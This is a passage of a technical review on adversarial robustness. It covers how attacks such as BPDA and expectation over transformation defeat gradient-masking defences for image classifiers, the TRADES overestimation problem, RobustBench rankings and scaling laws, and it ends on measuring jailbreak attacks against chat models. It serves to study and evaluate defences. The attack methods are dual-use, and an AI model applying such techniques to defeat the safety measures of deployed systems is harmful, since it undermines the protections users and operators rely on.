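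Their main tool against shattered gradients is the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the real defence, but replaces the flat function with a similar smooth one when computing the gradient. In the example above, the attacker could treat the unit's output as equal to its activation, which is wrong by at most 0.010. The slope is then 1, and the gradient correctly shows that raising the activation helps. Against a random defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation.

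### Retests of altered inputs and activations

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and 80% when they added adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by replacing each hard step in the encoding with a ramp during the backward pass, which reduced robust accuracy to 0% without adversarial training and 30% with it.

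The original results already suggested that the white-box attack was too weak. It left the adversarially trained version with 80% accuracy, while adversarial examples made for a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, even though an attacker who can see the whole defence should do at least as well as one who can't.

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) is closer to activation thresholding. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) proposed randomly setting some of a trained network's activations to zero, most often the small ones. In a layer of m units, SAP makes m random draws, each picking a unit with probability proportional to the size of its activation. It sets the units that are never picked to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. An activation of average size is kept about 63% of the time, and one a hundredth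 of that size about 1% of the time.

Under an iterative attack with a budget of 4/256, SAP raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 31.0% to 76.7% without any retraining. But adversarial examples made for the unpruned network reduced the pruned network's accuracy to 50.8%. Dhillon and colleagues explained that attacks on the pruned network are noisier and take far more computation. That is a reason to distrust the 76.7%, since an attacker can use the unpruned network to generate the examples.

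Athalye and colleagues reported 0% accuracy for SAP at a perturbation size of 0.031, but their retest contained an error. Dhillon, who had worked on SAP, and Carlini, who had worked on the retest, found in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) that the 2018 code ran the pruned network once per image, while the real defence averages several runs. The published attack mostly failed against a correct version that averaged 100 runs. Even with more than 10,000 steps, it made the network assign fewer than half of the images to a chosen wrong class.

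Dhillon and Carlini then applied BPDA, keeping the random pruning in the forward pass but taking gradients from the unpruned network. SAP's accuracy fell to 0.1%, so the 2018 conclusion still held despite the flawed experiment. They add that nobody would have found the mistake if both groups had not released their code.

A third defence, k-winners-take-all, is designed to make gradients useless by keeping only the largest activations in each layer and setting the others to zero. Tramèr and colleagues retested a version that keeps one activation in ten and found that the loss stays nearly constant as the image changes and then jumps, even when the total change is below 0.1%. Ordinary PGD with 400 steps seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

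Their successful attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each of 100 steps, which smooths out the jumps and reveals the overall slope. The table gives claimed and retested accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent. All budgets are about 8/255, except that SAP's claimed figure is for a budget half as large.

| Defence | Claimed | Retested |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50 | 0 |
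| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80 | 30 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 76.7 | 0.1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 13.1 | 0 |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0 | 0.16 |

The two rows with adversarial training matter most for anyone who wants to combine methods. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for PGD training without thermometer encoding, so adding the encoding lowered accuracy by 17 points. Adversarial training usually gives roughly 50%, but with k-winners-take-all, accuracy was close to zero. The attack used during training relies on gradients that the defense makes unreliable, so it produces weak adversarial examples, and the network learns to resist only those. Training on the attack that worked would take two million gradients per image, compared with ten for ordinary PGD training.

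Chen and colleagues avoid this problem because they add the threshold after training. They trained their networks on adversarial examples made with intact gradients, and the weights retain the effect of that training. If a better attack got around the threshold, robust accuracy would probably fall back to near that of the unmodified network, not to zero.

### Penalties on the class scores

Changes to the training loss can mask gradients too. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) added a penalty to adversarial training for differences between the raw class scores (logits) of an image and its adversarial version. They reported that accuracy on ImageNet under PGD rose from 1.5% to 27.9%. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), other researchers soon got past the defence simply by running PGD for more steps. The loss around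 each image was bumpier than in ordinary networks, and the gradients near the starting point were small.

Two related penalties need no attack loop, so they would add very little compute to training if they worked. Clean logit pairing pulls together the scores of pairs of unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large scores. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) reports that both make it harder for gradient attacks to find adversarial examples but provide no actual robustness. PGD with default settings missed adversarial examples that it could find with many random restarts and a wide search over its settings. Logit pairing combined with adversarial training did not improve much on adversarial training alone.

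### When TRADES overstates robustness

Like logit pairing, the TRADES penalty compares predictions for clean and attacked images, so the failure of logit pairing raises doubts about TRADES too. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 repeatedly with β = 3, batches of 256 images and a constant learning rate of 0.1, changing only the random seed. Two of the runs gave these results:

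| Test | Normal run | Misleading run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 53.63 | 55.93 |
| Ten-step PGD | 24.41 | 28.72 |
| Square Attack | 24.26 | 12.15 |
| AutoAttack | 20.27 | 10.42 |

The second network is more accurate on clean images and under PGD, but it is only half as robust. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, broke far more of its predictions than PGD did. Someone who used PGD to choose between the two networks would pick the less robust one. The same problem applies to choosing a checkpoint within a run, which researchers commonly do with PGD.

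Li and colleagues counted a run as misleading if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. The next table shows how many runs met that criterion at a learning rate of 0.1.

| β | CIFAR-100, batch 128 | CIFAR-100, batch 256 | CIFAR-100, batch 512 | CIFAR-10, batch 256 | Tiny ImageNet, batch 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 3 |
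| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 3 |

Small β, small batches, many classes and a high learning rate all made the problem more common. With β = 3 and batches of 128, all ten runs were misleading at a learning rate of 0.05, but none were at 0.01.

These counts probably overstate how often the problem occurs in practice, because most people lower the learning rate during training. When Li and colleagues did so, none of the three runs with β = 3 was misleading, but all three with β = 1 still were. Those with β = 1 averaged 28.80% accuracy under PGD and 4.82% under AutoAttack.

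The cause seems to be how TRADES makes its adversarial examples. The attack pushes the predictions for the clean and altered images apart, and training pulls them together. A network can lower the loss by making its predictions hard for that particular attack to change. In one misleading run, the network briefly classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, which should not happen if the attack works.

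When Li and colleagues replaced the TRADES attack with ordinary PGD, which uses the label, and kept the rest of the loss, the overestimation almost disappeared. AutoAttack accuracy was 19.98%, compared with 20.09% for normal TRADES runs, but clean accuracy fell from 53.42% to 50.26%.

The remedy they recommend keeps the TRADES attack and watches for trouble with a measure called the first-order stationary condition:

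FOSC = ε · ‖g‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x, g⟩

Here x′ is the altered image at the end of the attack, and g is the gradient of the loss there. The first term is the most that any permitted change could increase the loss if the loss were linear with gradient g. The second is how much the attack's own change would increase it under the same assumption. The difference is near zero when the attack has converged and large when the gradient keeps changing direction. It is also zero when g is zero, so this measure would miss gradient masking by saturated units.

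The software computes FOSC after every epoch. If the value exceeds a threshold, the software does not keep that checkpoint and adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. The noise causes a large update, which moves the network out of the region where gradients are misleading. Li and colleagues got the idea from runs that recovered on their own after a similarly large update. With the same seeds, this method raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.92% to 19.99%, close to that of normal runs. It adds almost no computation because it alters only ten of the 195 batches in an affected epoch.

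AWP did not help, although it is supposed to smooth the loss. With β = 3, all ten runs with AWP were misleading, compared with seven of ten without it. Li and colleagues suggest that flattening the loss overall leaves small rugged areas unchanged.

None of this undermines the matched comparisons in which TRADES beat ordinary adversarial training by one or two points, because they used AutoAttack or similarly strong tests. The β sweep by Zhang and colleagues is less reliable because they measured robustness only with PGD. On CIFAR-10 the risk appears small even at β = 1, but anyone who lowers β to protect clean accuracy should check the result with Square Attack, particularly on a dataset with many classes.

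### Thresholding under different attacks

If thresholding only made a network more robust, strong and weak attacks should both become somewhat less effective. If it also made gradients less useful to attacks, those that depend most on a single gradient path should weaken much more. Chen and colleagues published enough results to compare these two possibilities. The table shows accuracy at 8/255 for RST-AWP, the CIFAR-10 network with the largest gain at the recommended setting.

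| Attack | Original | c^r = 2⁻⁸ | c^r = 2⁻⁷ | c^r = 2⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | not reported | 66.03 | 69.24 | 73.72 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 58.98 | 61.84 | 68.24 | 80.92 |
| Examples made for the original network | 60.04 | 62.10 | 65.10 | 70.53 |
| AutoAttack | 60.04 | 60.96 | 62.76 | 61.96 |

The gap between PGD and AutoAttack grows from 5.1 to 6.5 to 11.8 points as the threshold rises. Some gap is normal because AutoAttack combines several attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail, but that does not explain why the gap more than doubles when only the threshold changes. The gap also grows for the other nine networks when the threshold rises from 2⁻⁸ to 2⁻⁶. On CIFAR-100, it grows from 5.8–7.5 points to 11.6–17.3 points.

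The Carlini-Wagner results support the same conclusion. On the original network, this attack was about as effective as AutoAttack. With the threshold at 2⁻⁶, it left accuracy 19 points higher than AutoAttack did and fooled the network on only about seven in a hundred images beyond those it already got wrong. The attack was the same in both cases, so the threshold must have disabled it.

Every Carlini-Wagner figure in the tables is a multiple of 0.02, which suggests that Chen and colleagues used 5,000 test images for this attack instead of all 10,000. That could explain why the attack appears slightly stronger than AutoAttack on the original network. Sampling error on 5,000 images is well under one point here, so it can't explain a gap of 19 points.

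At 2⁻⁶, the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack was also less effective than adversarial examples transferred from the original network, leaving 80.9% accuracy compared with 70.5%. In the SAP experiments, a reversal like this was the first sign of a problem. It is weaker evidence here because the transferred examples came from a stronger attack. They were evidently made with AutoAttack, since the first entry in that row equals the original network's AutoAttack accuracy, and the same is true of the other CIFAR-10 networks. A fair test would compare transferred Carlini-Wagner examples with the same attack run directly.

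RST-AWP is also the most extreme case. For DefEAT and LTD on CIFAR-10, the direct Carlini-Wagner attack at 2⁻⁶ was slightly more effective than the transferred examples. On CIFAR-100, it was three to four points less effective, but it was already weaker than AutoAttack by a larger margin on the original networks.

There is less reason for suspicion at the recommended 2⁻⁷, but still some. The next table shows the percentage-point gain from thresholding under each of the two attacks.

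| CIFAR-10 network | Carlini-Wagner, 2⁻⁷ | AutoAttack, 2⁻⁷ | Carlini-Wagner, 2⁻⁶ | AutoAttack, 2⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RST-AWP | 9.26 | 2.72 | 21.94 | 1.92 |
| DefEAT | 4.14 | 2.25 | 8.64 | 3.78 |
| LTD | 2.38 | 2.31 | 6.74 | 3.69 |
| AWP | 3.74 | 1.68 | 9.66 | 3.04 |
| TRADES | 2.08 | 0.94 | 7.52 | 2.51 |

The gain is smaller under AutoAttack, the stronger attack, in every row and for all five CIFAR-100 networks. For LTD at 2⁻⁷, the gains under the two attacks are nearly equal, as we would expect if the robustness were real. For the other four, AutoAttack removes between about half and two thirds of the apparent gain. An attack designed for the threshold might remove some of the remaining gain.

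### The developers' case against masking

Chen and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran several checks, most of them based on the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues had listed. They concluded that their method does not mask gradients.

One warning sign of gradient masking is that a one-step attack beats an iterative one. In their tests, PGD was stronger than FGSM for every network, threshold and budget, except in one case that looks like a misprint. This rules out the most severe masking, in which following the gradient is useless, but not partial masking, which can weaken PGD and still leave it stronger than FGSM.

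They also checked that accuracy falls to zero when the attacker has a large enough budget. Under PGD, every network reached 0% at 96/255. But at 16/255, raising the threshold from 2⁻⁸ to 2⁻⁶ increased the AWP network's accuracy under PGD from 30.50% to 54.95%. The same change added less than three points under AutoAttack at 8/255. A 24-point gain at twice the attack budget is hard to believe, and there is no AutoAttack result at 16/255 to confirm it.

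They compare white-box and black-box attacks using AutoAttack, which includes both kinds. They argue that the black-box attack, Square Attack, did not find additional adversarial examples, since accuracy under all four attacks combined rose. But that accuracy can rise even if the gradient attacks are failing and Square Attack is now finding most of the adversarial examples. Only separate results for each attack could settle this, as they did for TRADES, and the paper doesn't give them.

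The transfer test is more reassuring, because AutoAttack was stronger when run directly on the thresholded network than when its examples were transferred from the original. This held for all ten networks and all three thresholds, so direct attacks on the thresholded network still work, even if imperfectly. For RST-AWP at 2⁻⁶, thresholding raised accuracy on the old examples by 10.5 points, but rerunning AutoAttack removed most of that gain (8.6 points).

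Randomized smoothing provides evidence that doesn't depend on attack gradients. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the network classify each one, and uses the winning class's share of the votes to prove how far the image can be changed without changing the winner. Thresholding slightly improved this proven robustness for three of the four CIFAR-10 networks, but not for AWP. Gradient masking cannot produce such a gain. However, the proof applies to the vote under noise, not to the network as normally used, and resistance to random noise poorly predicts resistance to an attack.

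The last check uses the version of Swin-L with permanently zeroed weights, which kept just under a third of the full method's gain. Chen and colleagues present this result as evidence against masking, but it is evidence only for that part of the gain.

Passing such checks does not show that a defence is robust. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) examined a defence that adds learned amounts of random noise to a network's weights or activations. It had shown none of the five warning signs from 2018. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise. At a perturbation size of 4/255, one version of the noise raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When they averaged the attack's gradient over 25 random draws, accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network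 without noise.

Clean accuracy in the same experiment rose from 78.12% to 82.02%. Popovic and colleagues' result shows that a change can improve clean accuracy while reducing true robustness, so thresholding's gains in clean accuracy do not prove that its gains in robustness are real.

The 2024 preprint on thresholding mentions adaptive attacks, but its tables include only general ones (FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack), none of them built for the threshold. No independent retest of the method seems to have been published. The gains of one to three points at 2⁻⁷ are therefore plausible but unconfirmed. At 2⁻⁶, the evidence for masking is strong enough that the AutoAttack results deserve less trust.

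### Checking a gain of one or two points

In retests of defenses like SAP and k-winners-take-all, a rough attack was enough to show that robust accuracy collapsed. Verifying a one-point difference on CIFAR-10 requires an attack close to the best possible, because the difference depends on whether 100 test images are safe.

The easiest way to improve these tests is to use results that the developers of a defence often already have. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each image by the attack that does best against it, instead of reporting each attack's average separately. With a threshold of 2⁻⁷, the TRADES network withstood AutoAttack on 5,380 images, 94 more than without the threshold. Examples transferred from the original network fooled it on 4,491 images. If at least 94 of those are among the images that survived AutoAttack, the whole gain disappears, and the developers could check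 this without running a new attack.

An attack on the threshold itself is also easy to design. BPDA would keep the threshold in the forward pass and ignore it in the backward pass, as Dhillon and Carlini did with SAP. Thresholding changes each activation by at most c, so the approximation should be good. Each step takes no longer than a step of PGD. The attacker could also handle the jumps by averaging gradients over randomly shifted copies of the image, as in the attack on k-winners-take-all. Some runs should start from the transferred examples, which are already adversarial for a nearly identical network.

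An adaptive attack can still be too weak to test a defence properly. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they studied, although nearly all of the developers had tried adaptive attacks. Many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it to fit the new one. Others had stopped after too few steps, or maximised a loss that could rise without the network making a mistake. Developers can guard against stopping too early by repeatedly doubling the number of steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. An attack that takes ten times as long is still valid, because slowing down an attacker does not make the network more robust.

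Testing both versions of a network on the same images reduces sampling error, because only images whose result changes contribute to it. If 5% of 10,000 images change, the standard error of the difference is about 0.22 percentage points. A one-point gain is then unlikely to be due to chance, but the TRADES network's 0.11-point gain at 2⁻⁸ could easily be. Methods that retrain the network also need to be tested with several random seeds. In Li and colleagues' experiments, even normal TRADES runs had a standard deviation of 0.28 points under AutoAttack, and a single unrepresentative run could have reversed the comparison.

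Testers should also run any attacks they add against the unmodified network. AutoAttack doesn't find every adversarial example for ordinary networks either, so a longer or better attack may lower their accuracy by a few tenths of a point. If testers run that attack only against the new method, a real gain of half a point could disappear from the comparison.

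## Leaderboards and scaling studies

On the public leaderboard RobustBench, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has 44.04% robust accuracy, and the first-place network has 73.71%. The best network trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 images falls about halfway between them. The first-place network is much larger and was trained on hundreds of millions of generated images. These entries help readers judge the value of a one- or two-point gain from a low-cost method.

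### How RobustBench scores a network

The RobustBench team runs AutoAttack on each network with the usual perturbation budgets instead of relying on the developers' results. If another attack gives a lower robust accuracy, the team also lists that figure and ranks the network by it.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2021) excludes three kinds of defence that can make standard attacks fail without making the network much more robust.

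- **Zero gradients.** This happens when a defence rounds the input, for example. Attacks without gradients are weaker, and someone has to adapt BPDA to each defence.
- **Randomness.** The same image can get different answers on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
- **Optimisation while classifying.** Some defences solve an optimisation problem for every image. Computing gradients through that process is very difficult or takes far too much computation.

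These rules exclude thermometer encoding and stochastic activation pruning. They allow activation thresholding, because its gradients are zero only for small activations.

AutoAttack also flags results that may be unreliable. For one k-winners-take-all network, Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient attacks had finished, a sign of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

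### The leading entries

In April 2026 the CIFAR-10 leaderboard had 99 entries. The networks in first and third place come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and those in fifth and tenth come from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023). The last column gives the lowest robust accuracy any attack has produced.

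| Rank | Entry | Generated images | Clean | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 94 layers | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 300 million | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| 3 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 82 layers | 300 million | 93.11 | 71.59 | 71.59 |
| 4 | RaWideResNet, 70 layers | 50 million | 93.27 | 71.07 | 71.07 |
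| 5 | Wang and colleagues, 70 layers | 50 million | 93.25 | 70.69 | 70.69 |
| 6 | MixedNUTS, two networks combined | 50 million | 95.19 | 70.08 | 69.71 |
| 7 | RaWideResNet with MeanSparse | 50 million | 93.24 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| 8 | Adaptive smoothing, two networks combined | 50 million | 95.23 | 68.06 | 68.06 |
| 9 | Decoupled-KL loss, 28 layers | 20 million | 92.16 | 67.73 | 67.73 |
| 10 | Wang and colleagues, 28 layers | 20 million | 92.44 | 67.31 | 67.31 |

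All ten entries use wide residual networks and generated images. At least six use TRADES or a close relative. Bartoldson and colleagues and Wang and colleagues trained their four networks with TRADES at β = 5 and weight averaging. A fifth entry, MeanSparse, modifies one of those networks, and a sixth uses the decoupled-KL loss, a variant of TRADES. The leaderboard doesn't list the loss, so the number may be higher. AWP's own entries rank 33rd with outside images and 56th without.

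The best entry listed as using neither outside nor generated images ranks 38th, at 58.09%. Four entries for faster forms of adversarial training, including those of Wong and colleagues and Shafahi and colleagues, score between 41.47% and 44.83%, close to the score of the network of Mądry and colleagues.

The leaderboard doesn't include every strong result. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reported 74.97% under AutoAttack, 1.3 points above the leader, but their network was not on the list in April 2026. They also trained with TRADES, weight averaging and generated images.

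Transformers lead on ImageNet, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the larger supply of training data. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, developed a training scheme that works across several architectures, including transformers. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* later reported record AutoAttack accuracy on ImageNet from giant models trained on web-scale data.

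### Thresholding and MeanSparse

Chen and colleagues claimed the best robust accuracy on RobustBench for their thresholded networks, based on their own AutoAttack runs. Their 71.70% on CIFAR-10 would have ranked third in April 2026, but neither the CIFAR-10 nor the CIFAR-100 leaderboard included any of their thresholded networks.

Both lists do include MeanSparse, a similar method that removes small deviations from an activation's mean instead of small activations. An adaptive attack that combined AutoAttack's version of PGD with BPDA gave these results on RobustBench.

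| Original network | Original, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

MeanSparse appeared to add 1.0 to 2.1 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but every network with MeanSparse was less robust than the original under the adaptive attack. AutoAttack's reliability flag gave no warning in any of these cases.

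This is the closest thing to an independent test of thresholding. Thresholding raised the same CIFAR-100 network's accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.3 points. It uses a different function from MeanSparse, so its gain might survive an adaptive attack, but the MeanSparse results make this less likely.

### Training on generated images

Wang and colleagues tested how much generated images can improve adversarial training. They generated the images from random noise, using a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10's training set. They specified the class of each image in advance, so each came with a label. For their set of one million, they generated five million images and kept the 20% that an ordinary classifier labelled most confidently.

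They then trained the same 28-layer network with different numbers of generated images. Every run lasted 400 epochs of 50,000 images each. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy.

| Generated images | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 100,000 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 500,000 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 10 million | 64.19 | 64.28 |
| 50 million | 64.53 | 64.51 |

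The first million images added 9.0 points, and the next 49 million added 1.2. Robust overfitting disappeared at about 500,000 images.

The 9.0-point gain took no extra training time in this comparison. However, the baseline, which was trained without generated images, performed best at epoch 91, so early stopping could have saved more than three quarters of its run. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to generate the images.

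Image quality also affected robust accuracy. Researchers measure quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower values are better. Training on a million generated images gave 57.78% robust accuracy when their FID was 35.54 and 63.35% when it was 1.82. Replacing an older diffusion model with a newer one raised robust accuracy from 60.73% to 63.96% with the same network, number of images, batch size and number of epochs.

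β mattered less than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Raising it from 2 to 5 added 1.0 point under AutoAttack, compared with 2.4 under PGD in their sweep, and values above 5 brought no further gain.

Diffusion models may also be useful for more than the images they generate. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains classifiers to match a diffusion model's internal representations, which consistently improved adversarial training across datasets.

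### Longer training and larger networks

Without new data, longer adversarial training soon stops helping. When Wang and colleagues doubled training from 400 to 800 epochs without generated images, AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint fell from 54.57% to 53.13%. With 20 million generated images, it rose from 63.69% after 400 epochs to 67.14% after 1,600, but only to 67.31% after 2,400.

Wu and colleagues separated the effects of network size and training length for vision transformers. The larger network took about 3.3 times as long per training step. The last column combines the time per step with the number of epochs.

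| Network | Epochs | AutoAttack accuracy | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2,000 | 71.31 | 1 |
| Larger | 2,000 | 72.17 | 3.3 |
| Smaller | 6,000 | 72.52 | 3 |
| Larger | 10,000 | 74.97 | 16 |

Tripling the training time of the smaller network brought slightly more robustness than switching to the larger one for 2,000 epochs.

The transformers also depended heavily on generated images. After 1,000 epochs, the smaller network had 56.85% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD when it trained on CIFAR-10 alone, and 73.77% when 90% of its training images were generated. Wu and colleagues always tested the last checkpoint, so robust overfitting probably lowered the first figure and exaggerated the gain.

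### Scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to predict how much robustness a given amount of compute can bring. They trained wide residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images of varying quality. The whole project took more than 200 training runs and over 10²² floating-point operations (FLOPs). For images of a fixed quality, their main formula is

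L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

L is the TRADES loss on test images under attack, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The constants A, B, E, a and b come from fitting the formula to the finished runs. A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second, but neither changes E, the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and images.

Training compute also depends on N and D:

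FLOPs ≈ 7,822 · N · D

For a fixed compute budget, doubling the size of the network means halving the number of images. According to the fitted formula, the best network size grows with compute to the power 0.48 and the best number of images to the power 0.52. With ten times the compute, the best choice is therefore a network about 3.0 times as large and about 3.3 times as many images.

The formula implied that the previous record holder, the 70-layer network of Wang and colleagues, was too large for the compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by using the same compute to train a smaller network, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images. The smaller network's AutoAttack accuracy was 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger one, and it needs less than a third as much computation to classify an image.

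The network that set the 73.71% record has 94 layers and was trained on 500 million generated images, 300 million of them distinct. Training took over 10²¹ FLOPs. The result beat the previous record by three percentage points. It used roughly seven times as much compute if the network has about 365 million weights, as the sizes of similar networks suggest.

The scaling laws predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, nearly a billion times the compute of the record run. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that 25,000 high-end GPUs would need about 3,000 years to do that much computation.

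The accuracy ceiling is less certain than the advice on network size, which further training runs confirmed. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the ceiling by extending their curves far beyond the data and converting the predicted loss into an accuracy. The estimate also depends on the choice of formula. One of the three they fitted has no term for loss that remains however much compute is used. For one set of images, it predicted a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is below the minimum of 0.55 or 0.56 in the other two.

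The study covers one kind of network on one small dataset. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that larger language models, for instance, are not consistently more robust. Adversarial training may still become more efficient as models grow. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured the compute needed to reduce the success rate of an attack on language-model classifiers to 10%. The compute grew with model size to a power of roughly 0.6, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much.

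### Images that people also get wrong

A ceiling below 100% makes sense if some attacks change what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team classified the attacked images and got about 64% right on average. If people classified all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

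The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the correct object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of these, most of the human participants made the same mistake as the network. A change of 8/255 can therefore sometimes turn a tiny picture of one thing into a picture of another, although researchers usually assume that the attack leaves the correct label unchanged.

Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%, but this score was bound to rise because the researchers removed only images that the network had misclassified. The match between human accuracy and the predicted ceiling may be partly luck, since it depends on three people and on attacks made for one network. Still, the study gives a good reason not to expect 100% on this test.

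### Low-cost gains and gains from scale

The table compares the gains from data and compute. For the larger wide residual network, the compute multiple is the ratio of weight counts.

| Change | Source | Gain in points | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First million generated images | Wang and colleagues | 9.0 | 1×, or over 4× with early stopping of the baseline |
| Next 49 million images | Wang and colleagues | 1.2 | 1× |
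| 2,400 epochs instead of 400 | Wang and colleagues | 3.6 | 6× |
| 70 layers instead of 28, and wider | Wang and colleagues | 2.2 | about 7× |
| Better balance of network size and data | Bartoldson and colleagues | 0.9 | 1× |
| New record instead of the old | Bartoldson and colleagues | 3.0 | about 7× |
| Larger transformer, 5 times the epochs | Wu and colleagues | 3.7 | about 16× |

The first million generated images add far more robustness than any low-cost method adds to a fixed network. After that, scaling takes a lot of compute for each further gain. In the comparisons that used more compute, each doubling of compute added between 0.8 and 1.4 points. A low-cost method that reliably added two points to such a network would therefore match the gain from roughly a fourfold increase in compute.

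The gains of one to three points from low-cost methods mostly come from networks trained on little data, and they seem to shrink when data is plentiful. The newer decoupled-KL entry scores only 0.4 points higher than the 28-layer network of Wang and colleagues, which has the same architecture and was also trained on 20 million generated images. On CIFAR-100, with 50 million images, its lead is also 0.4 points. AWP added half a point to robust self-training. Thresholding added 1.0 point to the 70-layer network of Wang and colleagues, but only under AutoAttack.

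### What the rankings leave out

Pan and Yao point out that leaderboard entries vary in architecture, training schedule and data, so a higher rank may not reflect a better training method. For example, TRADES leads ordinary adversarial training by 53.08% to 44.04% on the leaderboard, but only by one or two points in matched comparisons.

The leaderboard also has no column for training compute, and its column for extra data can mislead. The top entry used 300 million generated images but is listed as using no extra data, because the column covers only images from outside the dataset. Readers have to check the original paper to find out how much compute and data a method uses.

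Pan and Yao also warn that very large generated datasets may blur the boundary between training and test data and make networks look more robust than they are. For CIFAR-10 the risk seems limited, because Wang and colleagues used a diffusion model trained without images from outside the dataset. Their results on Tiny ImageNet are harder to interpret. Robust accuracy was 23.40% with a generator trained only on Tiny ImageNet's training set and 31.30% with one trained on the full ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the second generator may have learned from some of the test images, although it also had far more legitimate data. Testing both networks on newly collected photographs would show how much of the roughly eight-point difference reflects real robustness.

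## Experiments on language models

Attackers of chat models change text instead of pixels, usually to get an answer that safety training should prevent. Researchers call these attacks jailbreaks. All three families of low-cost methods have counterparts for language models, but the few experiments that compare them with adversarial training use models with at most about 8 billion parameters.

### How researchers measure robustness in text

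The main measure is the attack success rate, where lower is better. For a text classifier, it is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack turns into mistakes. For a chat model, it is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Another language model usually judges the answers. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, compared their judge with a human on 200 answers and found 91.6% agreement. Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because the judges, requests and attacks all differ. Text has no natural equivalent of ε, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

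A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also test whether models answer harmless requests and how well they do on general exams. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) used 40 harmful requests, 40 simple harmless ones and three exams of knowledge and reasoning. Each set of requests is so small that one answer changes its score by 2.5 percentage points.

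### Why adversarial training is slow on text

An attacker can change a pixel value slightly in the direction of the gradient. But text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), and there is usually no token a small step away in the right direction. Gradient-based text attacks therefore use the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens. They then run the model on many altered texts to find the best replacement, and repeat the process to find the next.

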